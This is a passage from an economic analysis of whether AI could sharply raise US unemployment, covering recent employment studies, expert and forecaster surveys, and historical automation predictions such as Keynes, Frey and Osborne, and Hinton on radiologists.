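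Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and the margin of error then includes zero. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books and courses, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also found the gap in occupations where few workers have a degree, which supports the AI explanation.

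Timing is another reason for doubt. The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when people could do them from home, and were already losing ground before ChatGPT appeared. Young people's employment in them rose 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17, which came after November 2022 and took exposed jobs well below their position in 2018 and 2019.

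ADP's clients may be unrepresentative, because large firms and occupations exposed to AI are more common among them than in the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources show similar gaps, of over 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the Census Bureau's data show young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Some young people may also have found exposed jobs in start-ups and other firms that ADP's sample leaves out.

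Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge a further weakness in their comparisons of young workers within the same company, which remove the effects of anything that affects the whole firm. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* reports that these estimates still point towards a decline but have become more sensitive to the exact method.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young office workers, but by less than 19%. Rising interest rates, overhiring and tax law can't explain a gap that keeps widening and is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. The results for education and the census comparison still allow for other causes. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers in the US and the UK have found similar effects on young people in jobs exposed to AI.

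### What these figures say about the next ten years

It is already hard to believe that AI has been steadily raising unemployment since ChatGPT's release at the pace needed to triple it in ten years. Tripling the rate over ten years would add an average of 0.84 percentage points a year. If AI had been adding that much since November 2022, when the rate was 3.6%, unemployment would now be about 7%. The one-year version of Amodei's prediction has also failed, since unemployment is slightly lower than when he made it in May 2025.

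A late rise is much harder to rule out. Suppose AI adds 8.4 points to the unemployment rate by 2036 and its effect doubles every year until then. Today's effect would be less than 0.01 points, or about 14,000 people, too few for any survey to detect. If the effect doubled every two years, it would now be about 0.26 points. The monthly unemployment rate varied by almost that much between March and October 2026, with no clear trend. A forecaster who expects a rise of half a point and one who expects a late tripling would both predict today's low rate.

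The boom in AI spending may also be masking some of AI's harm to employment. Rainey credits investment in AI for much of the recent growth in manufacturing, which added 13,000 jobs in November. AI's effect on office jobs may come later than these gains. If the boom ended just as companies began to replace staff with AI, unemployment could rise for both reasons.

If unemployment starts rising, the rate alone won't show why. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that natural disasters, economic disruptions and the time of year also affect unemployment and benefit claims. AI's effects are especially hard to isolate because they are spread over many workplaces.

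### Which figures would move first

Employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss people, and both changes take time to affect the unemployment rate. If AI were about to cause a large rise, the signs would probably appear in roughly this order:

- Hiring in office-based industries would fall. Hires are a better guide than job openings, because AI makes it easy to advertise jobs that employers don't seriously intend to fill.
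- The employment gap would spread to older workers. Among people aged 26 to 30, growth in the most exposed occupations is already about 5 points behind the least exposed, although this could be chance. A clear gap among people in their thirties would be far more worrying.
- Unemployed people would take longer to find work. The monthly job-finding rate would drop well below October's 26% and stay there.
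- Layoffs would rise above 1% of jobs a month, especially in finance and professional services. New claims for unemployment benefit come out every week, so they would give the quickest warning, though they miss the many people who don't apply.
- Participation would fall among graduates of working age, which would reveal people who had given up looking. In October 71.2% of graduates aged 25 and over were in the labour force, compared with 71.7% in June.

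The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the ADP figures by age and exposure every month, so it is the best place to look for the second sign. Fortune (2026) reported that employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to April, while employment in the least exposed grew by 0.1%. The difference is tiny, but the decline is new, since employment in exposed occupations had grown over the period since 2022 as a whole.

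Some alarming figures are misleading. In November, 28.0% of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger explains that the share rose because fewer people had recently become unemployed, while the number of long-term unemployed had barely changed. An increase in that number, currently about 2 million, would be a much stronger sign that displaced workers could not find new jobs.

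## What do economists and forecasters expect?

Most economists and forecasters do not expect unemployment to triple. In the largest survey, the median economist forecasts a rate of 5% in both 2030 and 2050. Economists expect AI to reduce the share of Americans who work, and to reduce it a lot if AI advances very fast. But they think most of the people affected would stop looking for work and so would not count as unemployed.

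### The Chicago Fed survey

The survey comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026, and four groups took part:

- 69 economists, nearly all specialists in AI, growth or technology
- 52 AI experts, of whom 27 work at AI companies and 25 work on AI policy
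- 38 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions
- 401 members of the public

Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questions and were asked for written reasons, so their answers should be more considered than those in an ordinary poll. But the researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with only 121. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous economists, such as Nobel prize winners. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and continent made the sample more like the full list of people invited, but it cannot correct for any special interest in AI among those who took part.

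All participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
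| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving taxis anywhere a person can | 47% |
| Rapid | Better work than any freelance programmer, paralegal, clerk or customer service agent; helping in any home or factory | 14% |

The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities, from 13% among superforecasters to 18% among the public. The scenarios don't specify how much employers use AI, so participants had to judge that themselves.

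### Forecasts of unemployment and participation

Participants forecast unemployment and participation overall, without assuming any one scenario, and then for each of the three scenarios. The tables show each group's median forecasts overall and for the rapid-progress scenario, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Unemployment rate | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
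|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% (4.3–5.6) | 6.0% (5.0–7.5) | 5.0% (4.0–7.0) | 6.0% (4.1–9.5) |
| AI experts | 4.8% (4.2–5.5) | 7.0% (4.9–9.9) | 5.0% (4.5–7.1) | 8.0% (5.0–13.5) |
| Superforecasters | 4.6% (4.4–5.5) | 6.0% (4.5–8.0) | 5.0% (4.2–6.0) | 5.7% (4.0–7.0) |
| Public | 4.3% (4.0–5.0) | 5.4% (4.2–7.0) | 4.8% (4.3–6.0) | 6.0% (4.4–9.9) |

| Participation rate | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
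|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% (60.0–62.5) | 59.3% (56.4–61.0) | 58.3% (55.2–60.5) | 55.0% (50.0–60.0) |
| AI experts | 61.3% (60.0–62.3) | 60.0% (56.9–62.1) | 59.7% (54.9–62.0) | 54.0% (44.1–61.0) |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% (60.0–63.0) | 59.0% (55.5–62.0) | 58.2% (54.0–61.0) | 54.6% (35.9–60.0) |
| Public | 62.0% (61.0–63.0) | 60.2% (56.9–63.0) | 60.0% (58.5–63.0) | 58.0% (50.0–63.0) |

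No group's median forecast comes near 12.6%, even if AI progress is rapid. AI experts gave the most pessimistic answers. If progress is rapid, a quarter of them expect unemployment of at least 13.5% in 2050, which would more than triple the rate.

Economists' most common reasons for expecting such capable AI to change the economy so little include slow and uneven adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of power and chips, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The median economist expects generative AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% under rapid progress. Both figures are below the 30% of tasks in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which helps explain why that scenario's unemployment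 rate is so much higher.

### How millions of jobs could go without much unemployment

The survey's best-known result is that AI could eliminate 10 million jobs by 2050. This figure applies only to the rapid scenario, in which economists expect labor force participation to fall from 62% to 55%. If progress is slow, they expect it to fall to 59.2%. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, a little over half of the fall in the rapid scenario, to AI. That is about 11 million people in today's adult population, which they round down to 10 million.

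The same method gives a much smaller figure, about 2.4 million people, for economists' overall forecast. They forecast 58.3% for 2050, which is 0.9 points below the slow scenario.

Both figures may be too low because they exclude any effect AI has in the slow scenario. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62% in 2050, three points above the economists' forecast for slow progress. AI could explain part of that gap, although the economists may just expect ageing and low immigration to lower participation more than CBO does.

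The table converts the economists' median forecasts for 2050 into numbers of people, to show how jobs can disappear while unemployment hardly rises.

| Per 1,000 adults in 2050 | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 562 | 517 | −45 |
| Unemployed | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Outside the labour force | 408 | 450 | +42 |
| **Unemployment rate** | **5.0%** | **6.0%** | **+1.0 point** |

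Rapid progress means 45 fewer people with jobs, but only three more who are unemployed. The other 42 have retired, given up looking or never started. If all 42 were looking for work, 75 people in a labour force of 592 would be unemployed, a rate of 12.7%. The economists' forecast for rapid progress therefore involves enough lost work to triple unemployment, but almost none of it shows up in the official rate. (The calculation combines two separate medians, so no single economist necessarily holds this view.)

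Over 24 years this is plausible. Few people who can't find work keep looking for a decade. Some retire early, some live on a partner's income, and some young people stay in education or never enter the job market. Economists emphasized people who drop out because their skills have become obsolete more than the other groups did. A few expected people to drop out more happily, because AI makes their households rich enough to choose more leisure. The official unemployment rate could be the same in either case.

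Over a shorter period, people who lose their jobs have less time to give up looking for work. The economists' forecasts for 2030 imply that about 18% of the jobs lost to rapid AI progress would show up as extra unemployment, compared with about 7% in 2050. A ten-year forecast falls between those dates, so the share would probably be higher than in 2050 but still a minority.

Economists expected that, under rapid AI progress, a large retraining programme would raise labour force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point and a government job guarantee would raise it by 2. Of these economists, 72% supported retraining, but only 14% supported the job guarantee.

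### How likely a tripling is in these forecasts

Participants also gave an unemployment rate that they thought had a 10% chance of being exceeded. The median economist gave 7.8% for 2030 and 9.8% for 2050. The median AI expert gave 8.3% for 2030, and many of the AI experts work for the companies building the technology. The typical member of either group therefore sees less than a 10% chance that unemployment will reach even the bottom of Amodei's 10 to 20% range by 2030.

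None of the groups gave a probability that unemployment would reach 12.6%, but their answers allow a rough estimate. A lognormal curve (a bell curve with a longer upper tail) fitted to the median economist's central and high figures gives a chance of 12.6% or more of about 0.4% in 2030 and 4% in 2050. Under rapid progress, the chance is about 3% in 2030 and 5% in 2050. The same calculation for AI experts gives 18% in 2050 if progress is rapid. These estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and they don't show the large differences between individuals. For example, a quarter of the economists see at least a one in ten chance that unemployment will exceed 13.7% in 2050.

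People betting on unemployment have given much higher odds than the survey respondents did. In early 2026 Octagon AI, a website that analyses prediction markets, listed contracts on how high US unemployment would go before 2030. The latest trades implied a 35% chance of a rate above 10% and a 23% chance of a rate above 12%. These odds are higher partly because a brief spike at any time before 2030 would win the bet, whereas the survey asked about a single date.

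The prices were unreliable, however. A contract that paid out if unemployment exceeded 6% cost 91 cents, while one that paid out if it exceeded 5% cost 88 cents. The second should have cost at least as much as the first, since any rate above 6% is also above 5%. In an active market, traders would have quickly profited from this error and corrected it, so these odds are weak evidence.

### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

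In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that forecasts about AI and jobs differed mainly because forecasters disagreed about how good AI would become. Karger and colleagues tested this by combining all the economists' forecasts into one wide range and calculating how much each source of disagreement or uncertainty contributed to its width.

| Source of the spread in unemployment forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
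|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about unemployment at a given pace of AI progress | 81% | 74% |
| Disagreement between economists about unemployment at a given pace | 15% | 25% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 3% | 1% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Economists' disagreement about the pace of progress has little effect on their unemployment forecasts, because they expect the pace to make little difference to unemployment. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a probability of 7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. Suppose one economist gives it 7% and another gives it 20%, and both expect unemployment of 6% under rapid progress and 5% otherwise. Their overall forecasts would be 5.07% and 5.20%, a difference of 0.13 percentage points.

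The largest source of spread in the forecasts is each economist's own uncertainty, much of which may have nothing to do with AI. A recession in 2030, for example, could easily raise the unemployment rate by several percentage points.

Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may also be disagreement about how capable AI will be. The rapid scenario sets no upper limit on capability, so one economist may have imagined AI that only just meets the description and another something far more capable. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because the written answers suggest people understood the scenarios in similar ways.

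### The Clark Center poll and the July statement

In May 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled economists on whether AI would cause a "substantial increase" in unemployment within ten years. Chicago Booth reported that, when weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of the answers were "uncertain", a quarter expressed disagreement and fewer than 10% expressed agreement.

This is compatible with the Chicago Fed survey, because an economist can think 5% is the most likely outcome and still be too unsure to rule out a large rise. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley noted that past innovations had not caused such a rise, but added that "this time could be different."

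The panel was more worried about pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earning power of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and 13% disagreed. Lower pay would hold unemployment down, as it does in Korinek and colleagues' model.

Two months later, many prominent economists signed a statement with a far more alarmed tone. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that it had more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel prize winners. Some signatories were computer scientists and technology executives rather than economists.

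The four-sentence statement says AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks and calls on leaders to steer AI towards helping people in their work.

The statement is good evidence that many leading economists take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that they expect unemployment to triple. It doesn't forecast unemployment or give a probability for any outcome, so someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects unemployment of 5% could sign it without contradiction.

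### What Metaculus forecasters expect

The forecasting site Metaculus has questions about dates closer to the ten-year horizon, and its forecasters can change their answers at any time. It has no question about the overall unemployment rate. The table shows the median forecasts on its dashboard on 5 December 2026, with the 25th to 75th percentiles in brackets.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
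| Total employment, compared with 2025 | 0% (−2.3 to +1.8) | −0.9% (−6.2 to +3.2) | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 7.9% (6.0–10.1) | 9.5% (7.1–11.7) | 10.5% (7.9–13.6) |
| Long-term unemployment | – | 2.8% (1.5–4.9) | 3.9% (2.2–7.0) |

If AI stopped improving on standard tests, the forecasters would expect employment in 2035 to be 0.7% higher than in 2025. They therefore expect further progress in AI to eliminate nearly 3% of jobs, or about 5 million.

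A 2.2% fall in employment is larger than it sounds because the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow by about 3% over the decade, as Metaculus points out. If the labour force grew enough to fill those extra jobs and everyone without a job kept looking for work, unemployment in 2035 would be about 9%. If half of the additional people without jobs stopped looking, it would be about 7%. Slower growth in the labour force would lower both figures.

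The long-term unemployment forecast also suggests a weak job market. About 1.1% of the labour force is now long-term unemployed by the official definition, 27 weeks or more without work. If the forecasters are using that definition, they expect the share to more than triple. It last reached 3.9% in 2011, when overall unemployment was 8.9%.

Metaculus forecasters also see a one in four chance that employment will fall by at least 11.3%. By the same calculation, that would raise unemployment to nearly 18% if everyone kept looking for work, or to about 12% if half of the additional people without work stopped looking. The forecasters therefore seem to see a much larger risk of unemployment tripling than the economists do. One of the site's professional forecasters expects "mass unemployment, relative to our standard of ~4%" by 2035.

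However, only 61 people answered the question about employment in 2035, and anyone can take part. Metaculus has a good record overall, but mostly on questions with much shorter horizons. The range is also wide even if AI stops improving, with forecasters giving a one in four chance that employment falls by more than 5%. They may therefore be unsure about the economy in general, or may find it hard to describe unlikely outcomes accurately.

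### What the public's answers imply

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make people, and how long displaced workers will take to find jobs. Anthropic then put the answers into the model of Korinek and colleagues. The typical person's answers imply unemployment of about 5% by 2030, close to the model's "substantial" scenario. About 10% of respondents gave answers in line with the "extreme" scenario, in which unemployment reaches 11.9%.

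That 10% is a share of people, not the probability of a tripling. The 5% depends on the model's assumption that other occupations will eventually replace every lost office job, so it is not the public's own prediction. Someone who expects AI to leave too few jobs for everyone could not say so in answering these five questions. The 401 members of the public in the Chicago Fed survey forecast unemployment directly, and their median for 2030 was slightly lower, at 4.3%.

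### Have the experts underestimated AI?

Expert panels have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to doubt all these forecasts. Expectations may already be rising. In a similar survey in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20%, twice as high as in the main survey, though the two surveys recruited different people, which may explain some of the difference. Semafor reported in the spring that economists had begun to take large effects on jobs more seriously.

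Even if rapid AI progress were certain, the median economist would expect an unemployment rate of only 6%. The newer survey did not cover unemployment, but its economists expected labor force participation of 55% in 2050 under rapid progress, the same as in the main survey. For unemployment to triple, economists would have to be wrong about how very capable AI affects the job market, not just about how fast AI progresses.

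In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expects business and analytical jobs to make up 21% of the labour force in 2030 and 20% in 2050, almost the same as now. Slow adoption could explain the forecast for 2030. It is harder to see why employers would still need so many of these workers twenty years after AI could do most cognitive work as cheaply and reliably as people. Cheaper services may create enough new demand to keep them employed, or human contact may matter more than it seems. But some economists may have forecast an economy much like today's without fully taking the scenario into account.

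The survey may have encouraged this by showing charts of past unemployment and participation beside the questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on them. History is a good guide to unemployment if AI progress is slow, but a much poorer one if AI can do most human work.

Metaculus offers a partial check on whether the AI advances of 2026 have changed expectations, because its forecasters could respond to them. They have not become more pessimistic about graduates. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which announced the project, gave a forecast of 12% graduate unemployment in 2035. According to Metaculus, that forecast was 11.6% in June and is now 10.5%, and the forecast for long-term unemployment in 2035 fell from 4.8% to 3.9% over the same six months. The forecast for total employment barely changed. Many new forecasters joined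 during that time, which could account for some of these declines, but there is no sign that faster AI progress has led this group to expect more unemployment.

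## How have earlier predictions of automation unemployment turned out?

Many economists who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment point out that people have predicted it for generations and it has not happened. The record looks more mixed in the original texts. Some authors gave no date, some did not predict unemployment at all, and John Maynard Keynes, one of the most famous, was an optimist.

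### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He meant unemployment caused by people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

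Keynes was right about living standards, since US output per person is already nearly eight times its 1930 level, but he was wrong about hours. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction of a fifteen-hour week "far off the mark", and Americans in private-sector jobs still work about 34 hours a week on average. At today's productivity, a fifteen-hour week would produce more than three times the 1930 income per person, but people mostly chose more income over more leisure.

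US unemployment did reach about 25% in 1933, three years after the essay appeared, but the main causes were bank failures and a collapse in spending. When the government spent heavily during the Second World War, unemployment fell to about 1%, even though machines had improved since 1930.

### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission

In March 1964 a group of activists, writers and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They believed that "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, would soon leave much of the population without work. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), as they called themselves, reasoned as follows:

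1. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than the post-war average.
2. People without jobs could not buy what the machines produced, so other workers would lose their jobs too.
3. Private employers had almost stopped creating jobs. Of 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962, the committee credited only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts.
4. The official unemployment rate of 5.5% hid half of the problem. It covered 4 million people, but more than 8 million wanted work.

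The committee concluded that every family should have a right to an adequate income, with or without a job. It expected "no significant job creation" by private employers in the coming years, but gave no precise date.

That prediction failed quickly. Private employers added more than 9 million jobs by 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5%. The committee had also thought that Black unemployment could not drop substantially, but the rate for non-white workers fell from 10.8% in 1963 to 6.4% in 1969. Labour force participation rose too, so unemployment did not fall because people were giving up on work. The Vietnam War helped lower unemployment by raising military spending and drafting young men, and the committee had warned that military spending was propping up employment. But private employment kept growing for decades after the war. The committee was closer to the truth about men, since the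 share of those aged 25 to 54 in the labour force has fallen from about 97% then to about 89% now.

President Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on automation. *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), from the US Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, contains the hearings on the idea, and Congress approved the commission that August. The commission reported in 1966 that weak demand explained most of the unemployment of the previous decade. If output per hour grows by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, the economy has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment from rising. A large tax cut in 1964 had helped produce that growth, and unemployment was already below 4% when the report came out. The commission summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It still thought automation hurt particular workers, and proposed public jobs and a minimum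 income for them.

### Microchips, Leontief and Rifkin

According to Chicago Booth, a BBC science programme warned in 1978 that microprocessors would eliminate millions of jobs. British unemployment then more than doubled, from about 5.5% to nearly 12% in 1984. Most economists attribute the rise to high interest rates, a strong pound and the decline of heavy industry. By 2004 the rate was back near 5%, although computers had spread to almost every office. The warning must have seemed correct for several years, and people could mistakenly blame AI for a recession in the same way.

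In 1983 the Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief made a bleaker prediction. He expected people to lose their central role in production, as horses had when tractors replaced them. He gave no date, but he and Faye Duchin also made a detailed projection to 2000. They calculated that with intensive automation the economy would need 20 million fewer workers to produce the same goods and services, a reduction of about a tenth.

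By 2000 the economy was producing so much more than in 1983 that about 36 million more Americans had jobs, and unemployment was 4.0%. Leontief and Duchin were partly right about office work. They projected that clerical jobs would shrink from 17.8% of employment in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000, and the actual figure was around 14%, on a slightly different definition.

Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book *The End of Work* made a much larger claim, that machines could replace more than 90 million of the 124 million workers in the American labour force. The only timing he gave for this was "in the years ahead", though he expected mass employment in the private economy to disappear within a century. About 125 million Americans had jobs when the book came out, and about 164 million have one now. The century-long forecast has 69 years left, but Rifkin also argued that new industries would employ only a small elite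 of knowledge workers. Employment in private healthcare and education has since roughly doubled, and much of that work is neither elite nor well paid.

### Where Frey and Osborne's 47% came from

The best-known estimate of the past fifteen years is that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced it in *The Future of Employment* (2013), in four steps:

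1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering 138 million jobs, from the O*NET database.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including cashiers, paralegals and taxi drivers, and a 0 to the other 33, including surgeons, clergy and waiters.
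3. They described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings of things that machines found hard. Three ratings cover dexterity and cramped workspaces, two cover creativity, and four cover dealing with people, such as negotiating and caring.
4. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings. They then applied it to all 702 occupations.

In simplified form, the classifier gives each occupation a score, f, and turns it into a probability:

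Probability of automation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a 50% probability of automation, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of all jobs, while 19% of jobs were at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations they had labelled and predicting the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because nobody had yet automated the occupations.

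The classifier's results also contradicted some of the experts' labels. The experts had judged that machines could not do a waiter's job, but the classifier gave waiters a 94% probability of automation. The more than 2 million waiters account for about 1.6 of the 47 percentage points. The experts had labelled surveyors automatable, but the classifier gave them a probability of only 38%. Frey and Osborne considered these disagreements a strength, because they expected some of their own labels to be wrong.

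"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". This was not a forecast of unemployment. The paper states that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and its estimate left out wages, the cost of the machines, regulation and public resistance. Journalists and politicians nevertheless often repeated the 47% as a prediction of job losses.

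### Why another team got 9%

People with the same job title often do quite different work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) therefore used an international survey of what workers do in their own jobs. The paper estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities varied with workers' tasks, education and other characteristics, then used the result to predict a probability for each worker. Only 9% of American workers had a predicted probability above 70%.

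Bookkeeping clerks show why the figure fell so far. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of them do their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Shop assistants were given a 92% probability, but only 4% of them work with neither.

The lower estimate relies on the same 70 labels as the higher one, so the two are not independent. It also depends on counting only jobs with a probability of automation above 70% as at risk. Estimates of this kind tend to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle, which leaves fewer people above that threshold. A later OECD study of 32 countries, summarised by the Center for Jobs, put 14% of jobs above 70% and a further 32% between 50% and 70%. A threshold of 50% would therefore put 46% of jobs at risk, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's 47%.

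Arntz and colleagues also assumed that talking to customers and coworkers protects a job from automation. That was reasonable in 2016, but chatbots now answer many customers' questions.

### What happened to the high-risk jobs

The table shows nine large or well-known occupations from the high-risk group. The employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers.

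| Occupation | Probability of automation | Jobs in 2013 | Jobs in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistants | 92% | 4.5 million | 3.7 million |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Waiters | 94% | 2.4 million | 2.2 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | 1.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
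| Restaurant cooks | 96% | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Bank tellers | 98% | 0.5 million | 0.3 million |
| Telemarketers | 99% | 0.2 million | 0.1 million |

Together these occupations had about 16 million jobs in both years, while total employment grew by about 15%. Telemarketers and bank tellers declined steeply, but truck driving and accountancy grew faster than the economy. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD found a similar pattern in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using a different measure of risk. Employment grew by 18% in low-risk occupations and by 6% in high-risk ones. These risk scores were therefore somewhat useful for ranking occupations, even though high-risk jobs did not disappear.

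Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations looks worse now that AI can write and reason. They expected low-paid workers to be the most vulnerable. They gave writers a 3.8% probability of automation, developers of software applications 4.2% and mathematicians 4.7%, because they thought computers would be unable to do creative work for decades. AI has since advanced faster in those fields than in cooking or driving trucks. The second decade of their forecast ends in 2033, so the 47% total could still prove roughly right, but with a different mix of occupations.

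### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and American hospitals still struggle to recruit enough radiologists. At the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, the radiology staff grew by 55% in the eight years after his remark.

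AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's prediction as wrong, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, reports that Hinton has admitted his error. Hinton says he was thinking only of reading images. He was partly right about that task, since software now matches doctors at detecting many individual conditions. But he was wrong about the job as a whole, because radiologists also decide which scans to order, carry out procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Hospitals have also ordered more scans.

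### How many jobs industrial robots eliminated

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the best-known measurement of jobs lost to automation by comparing US local areas whose industries installed more robots between 1990 and 2007 with areas whose industries installed fewer. One additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Nationally, that came to about 400,000 lost jobs.

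If all 400,000 people were unemployed today, the unemployment rate would be about 0.2 percentage points higher. To triple, it would have to rise by 8.4 points, about 36 times as much. The losses mattered far more in the car-making towns of the Midwest, where employers installed most of the robots.

The national figure is less certain than the local one because people in areas with few robots also benefited from cheaper goods. Comparing areas cannot measure a benefit they all share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it with a model. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no overall loss of jobs in Germany, which has many more robots per worker than the United States. Robots reduced factory employment there, but service businesses hired enough people to make up the difference.

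### Why mass unemployment did not follow

In many industries, demand grew as machines made products cheaper. Suppose prices fall in line with productivity, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. Then:

Jobs are proportional to productivity^(ε − 1)

If productivity doubles and ε is 1.5, employment rises by 41%. If ε is 0.5, employment falls by 29%.

Automation can increase employment in an industry at first and reduce it later. The economist James Bessen found that nineteenth-century machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth. The number of American weavers still rose, because most people had owned few clothes and bought many more as prices fell. Once people had the clothes they wanted, further automation reduced the number of jobs.

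Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines helped to cut the number of bank tellers in the average urban branch from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. The total number of tellers in cities therefore fell by only about 7% (13 ÷ 20 × 1.43 = 0.93). People who doubted that automation destroys jobs often cited this example. Later, customers switched to banking on their phones, banks closed branches, and the number of tellers fell by about a third in the decade after 2013.

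Many of the people whom shrinking industries no longer needed found work in new occupations. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Slow adoption gave displaced workers time to move, as it did for the telephone operators. Arntz and colleagues add that most of the adjustment to computers happened within occupations, as people kept their jobs but took on different tasks.

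Farm employment fell from about 11 million in 1940 to 4.5 million in 1970, as tractors and mechanical cotton pickers replaced people, and many rural communities never recovered. But the losses were spread over thirty years, and even in the 1950s, when the decline was fastest, they equalled only about 0.4% of the national labour force each year.

The table shows the average US unemployment rate in the year of each prediction and later. (Leontief's is from 1983.)

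| Prediction | That year | Five years later | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | 8.7% | 20.1% | 14.6% |
| Triple Revolution, 1964 | 5.2% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
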